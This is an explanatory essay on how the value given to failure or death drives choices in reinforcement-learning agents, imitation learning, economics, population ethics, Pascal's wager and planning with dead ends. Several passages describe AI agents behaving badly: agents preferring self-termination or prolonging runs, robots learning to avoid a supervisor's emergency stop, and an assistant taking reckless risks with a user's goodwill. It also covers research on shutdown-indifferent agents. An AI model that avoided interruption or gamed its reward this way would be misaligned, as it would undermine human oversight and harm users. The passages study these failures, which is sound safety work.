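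In a task that never ends, every policy collects the same number of rewards, so adding a constant to each reward doesn't change the ranking. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) use this fact to speed up learning by subtracting the average reward, but they warn against doing so in tasks that end. In their example, an agent on a grid receives −1 at every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the shortest path. Centring changes each −1 to 0, which makes every policy equally good. If the reward were raised further to +1, the best policy would be to never reach the goal.

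In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on where its reward scale places zero. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could run, and a related agent that already knows how its environment works. In these models, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. The missing probability adds nothing to expected reward, which is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability, so the agent acts exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0 at every step.

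Suppose the agent with full knowledge can take an action that means certain death, which has a value of 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward shifts the range to −1 to 0. If the new rewards are all strictly negative, every way of staying alive has a value below 0, so the agent chooses to die. If the probabilities added up to 1, the same subtraction would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. It changes the ranking here because the implicit reward for death stays at 0 when the other rewards move.

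The proofs deal with certain, immediate death and don't show that an agent with positive rewards puts survival first. With failure valued at 0, such an agent would still choose option B over option A, even though B carries ten times the risk. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also dangerous.

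They also found a problem with the probabilities. Each time AIXI survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that the step was safe. Only its own death could count against this belief, and it can't learn from that. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the course of action it follows therefore tends to 0, whatever the true chance. An agent with that estimate would give the failure value almost no weight, however heavily its designers had penalized failure.

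Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the missing probability is a chance of death. AIXI combines the predictions of many programs, some of which stop producing predictions. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so the missing probability may reflect a gap in the agent's model rather than a danger in the world. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance, so that the agent considers every way of spreading it over possible continuations and evaluates a policy by the worst of them.

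In one of their examples, the interpretation changes which policy ranks higher. A safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A perilous action gives 2, but half the time the process ends before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3 if death is worth 0. Under the ignorance rule, the missing steps count as the lowest reward in this environment, which is 1, and the perilous policy is worth 4/3. The two policies tie when each step after death is worth 1/2, which lies between the values of 0 and 1 that the two interpretations assign.

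The ignorance rule passes the shift check because the lowest available reward shifts with all the others. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the missing steps count as −1, and the agent no longer gains by dying. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. If the missing probability really is a chance of death, their rule is another completion, one that treats death as exactly as bad as the worst life in the model. In the perilous environment, this penalizes death very mildly, since the worst life gives the same reward as the safe policy.

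### Zeros in practical training

Engineers met the same problem in agents that learn by imitation. In one family of methods, a second program estimates the probability D that a move came from an expert, and the agent earns a reward for moves that resemble the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that these methods implicitly give a reward of 0 to everything after a run ends. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the run. Another, log(D), is never positive, so the agent gains by ending it.

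Their simplest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the always-positive formula, these two moves give a discounted total reward of about 0.77. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing gets about 1.06, even though the move back gives almost no reward. The reward is supposed to make the agent copy the expert, but the agent gets more of it by taking the detour.

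They also tested how much of an agent's apparent skill came from assigning zero reward to the absorbing state. They set D to 0.5 for every move, so that the reward was a positive constant and contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright for longer earned more reward. In tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, an agent with the always-positive formula failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. When they also learned a reward for the absorbing state from the demonstrations, the agent soon learned the tasks.

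*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and recommends rewards that can be positive or negative. This may not be enough if ending an episode still counts as zero. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that such rewards are mostly negative early in training, when the agent's moves are easy to tell from the expert's, and that agents often learned to finish early.

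Robot designers now often add a constant reward for each step survived. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) includes one to keep a walking robot from ending its runs early at the start of training. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move like people, uses one partly to keep the total reward positive. These designers are setting a failure value on purpose, since with a bonus of c per step, a robot that falls loses c more reward for every step it misses.

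Standard test environments differ in the reward they give at the moment of failure. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists three simulated robots. The last step of a failed run includes a penalty of −1 for one of them and a reward of 0 for another, while the third still receives its usual bonus of 1, minus some penalties. These differences are small compared with the future reward a robot loses by stopping. If each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, a bonus of 1 on every later step is worth 99 in total.

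Ending a run can even outweigh the rewards that designers chose. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes robots that learn under a human supervisor with an emergency stop. The researchers set the reward for being stopped to zero but ended the run at each stop. Because a stop still meant losing future rewards, the robot learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The researchers' solution was to keep counting the estimated value of the state that followed the stop. That is reasonable for an emergency stop, because the robot can resume afterwards, but after an irreversible failure there is no such state to value.

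Giving failure a value of zero can also make an agent reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have a budget and must stop when it runs out. In its example, an AI assistant has built up 10 points of a user's goodwill and has one more answer to give. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The expected gains are 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is better. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has. With both losses cut to 10, the expected gains become 8 and 9, and the assistant gives the detailed answer.

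The cut removes 10 points from one loss and 90 from the other, so no single failure value could restore the original ranking for the right reason. The designer therefore has to record how bad each failure is. These records matter most when someone else bears the rest of the loss, as when an AI agent bankrupts a firm and the owner remains liable for its debts.

Another approach avoids valuing the end of a run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses agents trained to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so they try to do well within any given length but have no preference about how long they run. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in small grid worlds, where the agents could press buttons that delayed their shutdown. The agents learned to choose among the available lengths almost evenly while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed. That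 indifference is useful when people want to be able to switch a machine off, but it would be a poor guide for choosing between A and B, where the chooser cares about the difference in survival.

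## Estimating a value for failure

People often choose between options that differ in risk, and their choices are evidence of how bad they think failure is. A roofer who wants extra pay for working at a height has put a price on a small chance of death. If an analyst can work out that price, they can use it to estimate the failure value F. Most of the evidence concerns death, so the method is easiest to follow in that case.

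### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, or VSL. They estimate it from wages in dangerous jobs, surveys, and decisions such as raising a speed limit, which saves drivers time but causes some deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the $14.2 million figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

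The VSL is an amount of money, and F is a utility. To convert one into the other, consider the most that a person would pay for a small gain in safety. At that price, the utility lost by paying equals the expected utility gained:

payment × u′ = reduction in risk × (utility of being alive − utility of being dead),

where u′ is the utility of one extra dollar. Dividing both sides by the reduction in risk gives

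utility of being alive − utility of being dead = VSL × u′.

The result is a distance, so an analyst may set death at 0 and place life that far above it.

Suppose someone spends $71,000 a year and expects to live another 50 years. The VSL is 200 times their yearly spending. Let one unit of utility be the value of another $71,000 if each of those dollars were worth as much to the person as one extra dollar is now. Their remaining life is then worth 200 units, or 4 units a year without discounting.

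We also need to know how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) takes a curvature of 2 from earlier research on saving, asset prices and labour supply. With this curvature, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who spends twice as much. The utility of a year is then 5 − 1/c, where c is spending as a multiple of the present level. It equals 4 at present spending and 4.5 at double that level.

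To compare options A and B using these numbers, let 60 stand for the person's present life and 100 for the same life with spending doubled for good. Doubling adds 25 units over 50 years, while death takes away 200, or eight times as much. Death is therefore 8 × 40 = 320 points below 60, so F is −260. That is above the break-even value of −340, so B is better despite its 10% chance of death. The margin is small, since a VSL of $17.75 million would make the two options equal. If spending doubles for only one year, the loss from death is 400 times the gain, and A is clearly better.

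### Limits of the estimate

The VSL is a rate for small risks, and the payment people require grows faster than the risk. Suppose the person in the example must spend any compensation within a year. For a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the utility formula gives a required payment of about $1,450, close to the VSL figure of $1,420. For a 1-in-400 risk, the formula gives about $71,400, while the VSL gives $35,500. Above roughly 1 in 200, no sum is enough, because even unlimited spending can add only one unit of utility to the year. Multiplying $14.2 million by a 9-percentage-point difference in risk therefore applies the VSL well outside its range. Converting to utility first avoids this problem if the assumed curvature holds for such large changes.

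The estimate also assumes that people know the risks they take. If a job pays $1,000 more for a 1-in-10,000 increase in the chance of death, the wage implies a VSL of $10 million. But if the workers believe the risk is half that size, their choices reflect a VSL of $20 million.

Wealth also affects the dollar figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* derived a value of $9.1 million for 2012 from empirical studies, and projects later values by assuming that they rise in step with income. The model in Hall and Jones implies that the value grows about twice as fast as income, and they cite two studies that found roughly this. In the example, a year of life is worth 4 times present yearly spending. For someone who spends twice as much, it is worth 18 times that same amount, although its utility has risen only from 4 to 4.5.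 The richer person's higher VSL mostly reflects how little an extra dollar matters to them, so it is poor evidence that they have more to lose by dying.

The value of a statistical life measures what people will give up to improve their own chances of survival. It leaves out their relatives' grief, and it doesn't apply directly to a firm's bankruptcy. For a firm, the comparable evidence would be what the owners pay for insurance, or for a credit line that makes closure less likely.

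### What choices cannot reveal

The failure value cancels when two options are equally likely to fail, so a choice between such options can't help to measure it. For example, someone might be deciding how much to save when no savings plan affects their chance of dying. Replacing the 5 in the utility formula with 50 raises every plan's expected utility by the same amount, 45 for each year the person expects to live. The person saves exactly as before, so an economist can learn nothing about the utility of being alive from how much they save. To estimate it, the economist needs to observe a choice that changes the chance of survival.

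More information is missing when the odds are unknown. Savage's theory aims to recover both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. It treats an act as a list of consequences, one for every possible state of the world, including the states in which the person dies. The theory therefore includes F, but it also needs constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state, and some of these are impossible. In Savage's example, which *Context-Dependent Utilities* reproduces, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. One constant act would produce a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Constant acts are even stranger when the person dies in some states, because one might have to provide good health in those states too.

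In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, first published in 1987, Aumann objected that the value of a consequence can depend on the state in which it occurs. He described a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man would rather win $100 if she lives than $100 if she dies, because the money would mean little to him without her. Suppose he thinks her chances are even and values the prize at 1 if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. He will bet like someone who values the money equally in both cases but gives her an 80% chance, because each would value the bet on her survival four times as much as the bet on her death. Savage's method would therefore attribute the 80% estimate to him. Savage replied that the difficulty was serious, but he was willing to keep using imaginary acts until someone found a better theory.

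Later researchers on state-dependent utility looked for evidence that could separate the two explanations. In Edi Karni's approach, people rank hypothetical lotteries with stated odds, whose prizes combine a state with a sum of money. One prize might be "alive with $50,000" and another "dead, with $200,000 for the heirs". The rankings can place life and death on one scale, but they concern situations nobody has faced. Life insurance would be a more natural source of evidence, but the amount of cover people buy shows only how much they want their heirs to have extra money, not how bad they consider death.

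Drèze, in *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (1987), used the fact that people can often influence what happens to them. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bets someone will hold. Under one of the usual axioms, it doesn't matter whether the coin is tossed before or after the person learns the true state. Drèze weakened this axiom because a person who learns early that their bet pays only if they survive has time to be more careful. How careful people are under different bets is then evidence of how much they value the state itself. As with the VSL, this works because the person's choice changes the chance of survival.

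### How conventions for death drive results

Most economic models set the utility of death at zero. In the simplest ones, which add up the utility of each year lived, this is harmless as long as the analyst estimates the utility of being alive relative to death. Hall and Jones did this by adding a constant, b, to yearly utility, like the 5 in the example. They set b so that people aged 35 to 39 in 2000 would have a given VSL, then calculated how much the United States should spend on health. A VSL of $3 million gave b = 26.0, and $5 million gave 42.7. With the higher VSL, the best level of health spending in 2000 rose to 28% of GDP, almost double the actual share. Models that weigh economic growth from AI against a risk of extinction use the same kind of constant.

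The constant can give absurd results far from the income at which the analyst measured it. The formula 5 − 1/c falls below zero when spending drops below a fifth of its present level, which is $14,200 a year in the example. This implies that anyone who spends less would be better off dead, and would gain by risking death for a chance of riches. Billions of people live on less and don't appear to see their lives this way. The error comes from assuming the same curvature at every income, and a flatter curve at low incomes would remove it.

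A zero for death causes more trouble in recursive models. These build a lifetime's value backwards from the end, by combining each year's consumption with a single number for the uncertain future. Economists like them because they separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time. If a person survives with probability p to a future worth x, and death is worth d, the number for the future is

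(p × x^(1−γ) + (1 − p) × d^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)),

where γ measures risk aversion. Many studies of household saving simply leave out the term for death.

Suppose that γ is 2, the chance of survival is 0.9 and the future is worth 100. Without the term for death, the formula gives 100/0.9, or about 111, so a 10% chance of dying looks better than certain survival. When γ is above one, the term disappears only if d is infinitely large, so omitting it amounts to valuing death above any life. Setting d itself to 0 makes the whole future worth 0 whenever there is any chance of death.

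*Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (Cordoba and Ripoll, 2017) applied these preferences to health and longevity, and avoided the problem by keeping risk aversion below one. If γ is one half, omitting the term does mean d = 0, and the future in the example is worth 81. But in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020) object that this approach fails when people also strongly dislike uneven consumption, and most evidence suggests they do. With realistic death rates, the equation's only solution then gives every life a value of zero. Cordoba and Ripoll added a health term to correct the resulting spending patterns, but when this dislike is strong, the term makes better health lower a person's utility.

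The treatment of death also affects conclusions about pensions. Bommier and colleagues used a different recursive model, in which life is better than death, and found that more risk-averse people save less and buy fewer annuities, which pay an income for life. These people spend more while young and leave money to their heirs, so that an early death is less of a loss. Earlier studies that implicitly treated death as better than life had reached the opposite conclusion. Even with death rates fixed, as in those studies, the value of death affects choices in a recursive model. It might have seemed irrelevant because it cancels out when utilities simply add up.

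### States worse than death

Health economists measure the value of treatments in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0. Surveys can use a lottery, as in the holiday example, to place an illness between 0 and 1. Someone who is indifferent between living with the illness and taking a gamble with a 73% chance of full health and a 27% chance of death gives the illness a weight of 0.73. Hall and Jones used average weights of 0.94 at age 20, 0.73 at 65 and 0.62 at 85. With their curvature for money, these weights imply that a 65-year-old would give up 82% of her consumption to have a 20-year-old's health.

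Some people rate certain conditions as worse than death. For these conditions, the person instead chooses between certain death and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and the bad condition otherwise. If the person is indifferent, the gamble is worth 0, the same as death, so the condition has a weight of −p/(1 − p). Indifference at p = 0.8 gives a weight of −4, and indifference at p = 0.99 gives −99. A few such extreme weights can dominate an average, so researchers often rescale negative weights so that none falls below −1. One common method replaces −p/(1 − p) with −p, which changes the −4 to −0.8.

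This rescaling can reverse a decision. Suppose a health service can either cure one patient of this condition for a year or give a year in full health to three people who would otherwise die. The cure gains 5 QALYs on the original scale but 1.8 after rescaling, while the other programme gains 3 on both scales. The original weight follows from expected utility and the patient's answer. Rescaling makes averages more stable, but the new weight no longer corresponds to a risk that anybody would accept.

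### The value of extinction

For a catastrophe that kills everyone, an analyst could multiply the value of one life by the number of people alive. This leaves out everyone who would have been born later. How much their absence matters depends on a judgement about population that wage data cannot provide.

Suppose 8 billion people each have 40 good years left, and 100 billion more would each live 80 good years if humanity survived. A good year counts as 1 and death as 0. Several ethical theories count each later person as their lifetime welfare minus a critical level, the welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

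| Who counts | Loss from extinction, in billions of good years |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 320 |
| Future people too, with a critical level of 0 | 8,320 |
| Future people too, with a critical level of 40 | 4,320 |
| Future people too, with a critical level of 88 | −480 |

The choice of critical level can even change the sign of the value assigned to failure. At a critical level of 88, each future life is 8 below the level, and together these shortfalls outweigh the loss to people alive now, so extinction counts as an improvement. Few people would accept that, which is a reason to reject such a high level.

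The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. In the example, the deaths of the last 1% add 3.2 billion years to the loss if only present people count. If future people also count, with a critical level of 0, and humanity would otherwise have recovered fully, those deaths add another 8,000 billion years.

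*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) compares three ways to set the critical level. Classical utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so its critical level is 0. It therefore ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above any smaller, happier one, a result Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Average utilitarianism sets the critical level at the average welfare of the existing population. If that average is −10, adding a person at −5 counts as an improvement, even though the new person's life is not worth living. Millner prefers a fixed critical level somewhat above 0, which avoids both results. Its exact value is an ethical choice that he would leave to public debate.

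Average utilitarianism also has difficulty with extinction. The average welfare of no people is 0 divided by 0, so the theory leaves the value of an empty world undefined unless someone specifies it separately. Comparing treatments only by how their survivors fare has a similar problem, which is worst when nobody survives.

Philosophers also disagree about whether never existing has any welfare value. If it counts as 0, somebody with a good life is better off for having been born, and extinction deprives future people of that benefit. Others say that a person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even 0. Some of them conclude that the absence of future people is no loss, while others hold that a world can be worse without being worse for anyone. Setting a critical level avoids this dispute, because it requires judging which additional lives improve the world, but not assigning a welfare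 score to people who are never born. The analyst must first decide which lives are just worth living and score them as 0, because adding the same positive amount to everyone's welfare favours the larger population.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss from an unlikely disaster may not be negligible when nobody knows how fast the chance of disaster shrinks as the disaster gets worse. Otherwise, a finite loss multiplied by a tiny probability might be negligible, even with a large population at stake. From the climate studies of the time, he estimated a roughly 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and called that estimate wildly uncertain.

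His model has two periods. Consumption is 1 today and uncertain in the future. The amount society should give up now for one guaranteed extra unit later equals the expected value of that future unit relative to the value of an extra unit today. With a curvature of 2, the future unit is worth 1 if consumption stays the same, 100 if it falls to a tenth, and 10,000 if it falls to a hundredth.

Suppose that consumption growth follows a bell curve, but that society must estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. It then has to average over many possible widths, including very large ones. The resulting distribution has fat tails, so the chance of an extreme fall in consumption shrinks slowly as the fall gets bigger. In one illustrative case, doubling the fall on a logarithmic scale, from 10 to 20, makes it about a thousand times less likely but makes an extra unit of consumption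 485 million times more valuable. More data makes the probability shrink faster, but with any finite amount of data, the value of an extra unit still grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected value of an extra unit is therefore infinite. Weitzman called the general result the dismal theorem.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, or floor, to represent death or the end of civilisation. He derived it from a number λ, which works like the value of a statistical life but for a whole society, expressing the value of its survival in multiples of present consumption per person. At a curvature of 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). It is about 0.01 if λ is 100, roughly the ratio for an individual's life, and about 0.001 if λ is 1,000. If the future were certain to resemble the present, a guaranteed unit of future consumption would be worth about 1. A 1-in-100,000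 chance of ending up at the floor adds about 0.1 to that value if λ is 100 and about 10 if λ is 1,000. The answer therefore depends mainly on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that if utility has no floor, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus found it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman had anticipated this reply. A bound on utility makes the loss finite, but the recommended policy may still depend on where the analyst puts the bound.

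Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they are equally likely under every policy and do not affect the comparison. Other critics showed that an infinite value for the first extra unit does not justify unlimited sacrifice. Suppose future consumption has a 99% chance of being 1 and a 1% chance of being 0. The first unit saved for the future is infinitely valuable, but with a curvature of 2 and no discounting, the best plan is to save only about 13% of present consumption. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the best share is about 3%.

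Millner doubts that this is enough to dismiss the theorem, because it assumes that society can send a guaranteed amount to the future, whereas climate policy only changes the odds of disaster. When he modelled policy that way, using a common estimate of climate damage and a fat-tailed distribution of temperatures, expected welfare remained finite only if the curvature was below 1.5. Weitzman's later, steeper estimate of damage lowered the limit to 1.15. Both limits are well below the usual value of 2. At that value, if policy cannot thin the tail of the temperature distribution, every policy has an infinitely bad expected result, and expected utility gives no way to choose between them.

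The evidence on whether the relevant tails are fat enough is mixed. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption, and their tail appeared too thin for the theorem. But economic records cover only disasters that people survived. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each and examined the highest estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Two models had thin tails. In the third, FUND, the harm had no finite average at low discount rates, as the theorem predicts. A collection of 2,786 published estimates was also compatible with the theorem. These tests show how the models behave, and some of the thin tails follow from the modellers' assumptions. For example, PAGE, one of the two thin-tailed models, draws its uncertain inputs from ranges with fixed upper and lower limits.

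Millner found the objection to the utility function more convincing, and proposed functions that stay finite at zero consumption. With such a function, sufficiently unlikely outcomes cannot change the ranking of two policies. For example, if utilities span a million units and one policy leads by one unit, an analyst can ignore events with a probability below 1 in 2 million. A wider span lowers that threshold, so someone still has to decide how bad zero consumption is. In one of Millner's calculations, raising the parameter that controls this from 0.001 to 1 changed the value of a guaranteed future unit by a factor of about 100 million.

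Surveys of individuals may not determine the bound either. Millner constructed a society in which each person's utility at zero consumption is finite, but the sum of these utilities is infinitely negative. A very small share of extremely risk-averse people is enough to produce this result, and an ordinary sample would probably miss them. The example relies on the strong assumption that there is no upper limit on how risk-averse people can be.

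His last reply is that people die as consumption approaches zero, whereas Weitzman's formula in effect averages welfare over the survivors. Suppose yearly welfare is 5 − 1/c, as before, and population is proportional to the square of consumption. If consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level, average welfare falls from 4 to −95, but only one person in 10,000 is still alive. Total welfare, counted per member of today's population and with a critical level of 0, is then about −0.01, and it approaches 0 as the last people die. The total is lowest when consumption is a tenth of today's level, at −0.05, which is slightly worse than an empty world. The loss from extinction is therefore finite. It is 4 units a year for each person now alive, for as many years as humanity would otherwise have lasted at its present size and standard of living.

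## Treating failure as infinitely bad and ranking survival first

Someone who thinks that no finite number is low enough for F might set it at minus infinity. Option A survives with probability 0.99 and yields 60 if it does, so it is worth 59.4 + 0.01 × (−∞), which is minus infinity. Option B carries ten times the risk and is also worth minus infinity, as is a plan that is certain to fail. Only an option with no risk of failure ranks higher, and few real options are free of that risk.

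### The same tie in Pascal's wager

Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument about an infinite reward. Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should wager for God, which means living in a way that fosters belief, because the believer gains an infinite reward if God exists. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so wagering for God has infinite expected utility, while wagering against God has only finite expected utility.

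The philosopher Antony Duff objected in 1986 that plans other than wagering for God also have infinite expected utility, and Hájek developed the objection in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this mixed strategy is worth as much as wagering outright. Hájek adds that someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer might still come to believe one day, so going for a beer also has infinite expected utility. Pascal's argument needs only a positive probability because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, but for the same reason it can't favour one act over another.

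Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replied that an unbeliever who loses the toss has the same reason to toss again. The coin will land heads sooner or later, so the person may as well believe now. This reply doesn't solve the problem for an infinite penalty on failure, because it relies on further chances to choose, and A and B are already tied at the first choice. Monton also conceded that the reply does not work against delay. A plan to start believing in fifty years has infinite expected utility, since the person may live that long. Similarly, if a fatal explosion is treated as infinitely bad, a factory that can never remove all risk of one gains nothing by fitting safety valves today instead of in fifty years.

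George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the act with the best chance of the infinite prize. Applied to failure, his proposal is the survival-first rule. Hájek describes four other repairs, which do not all affect A and B in the same way.

One repair uses the surreal numbers, a system that contains infinite numbers of different sizes. Its first infinite number is ω, and half of ω is smaller than ω. If failure is worth −ω, A is worth 59.4 − 0.01ω and B is worth 90 − 0.10ω. A is better by 0.09ω − 30.6, which is infinite. Payoffs could outweigh survival only if the difference in the chance of survival were infinitely small. A difference of 1/ω, for example, would be worth one unit.

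Another repair is to give each act two scores, one for heavenly value and one for earthly value, and to compare the earthly scores only when the heavenly scores are equal. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. If survival is the first score, even an infinitely small difference in the chance of survival outweighs any payoff.

The remaining two repairs use finite numbers. In one, salvation is a finite level of happiness that lasts forever, and Hájek compares the long-run averages per unit of time. A finite earthly life adds nothing to such an average. This works for Pascal because all who are saved receive the same happiness. If A's survivors received 60 a year forever, B's received 100 and failure yielded nothing, the expected averages would be 59.4 and 90, so B would again rank higher. The other repair makes the reward finite but large enough to persuade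 even the most sceptical person who gives God's existence any ordinary positive probability.

Hájek thinks all four fail as versions of Pascal's argument. Pascal held that nothing could be better than salvation, but if salvation is worth ω, an outcome worth ω + 1 would be better. All four can still be used for failure, because a person can put survival first without believing that failure is the worst thing conceivable.

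### Success first, cost second

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, faced the same tie in planning theory. They consider an expedition to the top of Everest whose members treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. Every route carries some risk of death, so every plan has an infinite expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues therefore use the criterion that Teichteil-Königsbuch also proposed that year, which ranks plans first by their probability of reaching the goal and then by the average cost of successful runs.

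Their algorithm has two stages. The first finds the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state. It gives the goal a value of 1 and every other state a provisional value. For each action, it then averages the values of the states the action can lead to, and it gives the current state the highest average. It repeats this until the values stop changing.

The algorithm also searches for loops that keep values too high, and lowers those values. Suppose a climber can walk back and forth between two huts that both start with a provisional value of 1. Even if neither hut has a path to the summit, each keeps that value because the climber can always move to the other.

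The second stage removes the dead ends and every action that falls short of the best success probability. It then replaces the probability of each remaining move with its probability among successful runs. This is the move's original probability multiplied by the success probability of the state it leads to, divided by the success probability of the current state. The new problem has no dead ends, so a standard method can find the lowest-cost policy.

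For example, suppose a one-day climb from base camp reaches the summit with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends at an upper camp. A second attempt from there takes two more days and succeeds half the time. The probability of success is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A quarter of the successful climbs (0.2/0.8) need the two extra days, so a successful climb takes 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 days on average.

Maximising the probability of reaching a goal is the same as maximising survival only if the goal is to survive. When the goal is the summit, a climber who turns back alive has failed as much as one who dies. A route with a 90% chance of the summit and a 10% chance of death then ranks above a route with an 80% chance of the summit and a 20% chance of a safe return. An analyst who wants to put survival first should make coming home alive the goal and count the summit as a payoff, although the best plan is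 then probably to stay at home.

The criterion is still in use. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lists it as a way to handle problems where no policy is sure to succeed, alongside MCMP, which also puts success first but counts the costs of failed runs.

### When a finite penalty is large enough

Kolobov and colleagues also studied failures with a finite penalty. In their example, a person remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while an ordinary flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert would waste no more than the price of the ticket, so the ordinary flight is the sensible choice.

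Assigning a penalty D to each dead end can make a state from which the goal is still reachable score worse than a dead end. Suppose D is 100 and the only move from some state has a cost of 1.01, with a 1% chance of reaching the goal and a 99% chance of reaching a dead end. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, compared with 100 for a dead end. The same can happen with any other D if the move's cost is high enough. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state and incur the penalty D, so D is also the highest expected cost the agent will accept to try to reach the goal.

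If the penalty D is large enough, it puts success first. Kolobov and colleagues state a theorem that every finite problem has a threshold above which a finite penalty selects the same policies as an infinite one. A finite problem has a limited number of policies, so the best probability of success exceeds the next best by at least some fixed gap. Once D times that gap exceeds the most a riskier policy could save, no riskier policy can be selected.

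Their example has a starting state, a goal and a dead end with penalty D. A risky action costs 1 and fails half the time, and a safe action costs 3 and never fails. The expected costs are 1 + 0.5D and 3, which are equal when D is 4. This break-even penalty is the safe action's extra cost of 2 divided by the 0.5 gap in success probability. Above 4, only the safe action is optimal. At exactly 4, an agent that minimises expected cost may choose either, although the safe action succeeds twice as often.

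The theorem is slightly too strong, because the two criteria can break ties differently. In the earlier example of two policies that each succeed one time in three, every finite penalty favours the first policy, which costs less over all runs. The infinite-penalty criterion selects the second, which costs less over successful runs. A large finite penalty thus reproduces MCMP. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves the narrower result that the two criteria agree on cost when success is certain.

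Kolobov and colleagues tested the finite-penalty shortcut on 21 problems from planning competitions, six about stacking blocks that can explode and fifteen about driving. With a penalty of 500, it produced a policy that was optimal under both criteria on every problem. It was also at least ten times faster than the infinite-penalty method, which spends much of its time checking for traps. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but consider it easy to guess after looking at a problem.

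A penalty that works for one problem may be far too low for another, and Freire and Delgado prove that any fixed penalty selects the less safe policy in some problem. They also prove that a penalty equal to the expected cost of the safer policy divided by the gap in success probability is always sufficient. If the expected cost is 10,000 and the gap is one in a million, that penalty is 10 billion.

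### The river problem

Freire and Delgado's main objection is that putting survival first can require an enormous sacrifice for almost no gain in safety. In their example, a person wants to cross a river just above a waterfall. They can walk up to 9,999 metres upstream and then swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Each stroke moves a swimmer one place across with probability 0.8, or one place downstream with probability 0.2. Starting further upstream makes drowning less likely but never impossible, so a person following the survival-first rule must take the bridge.

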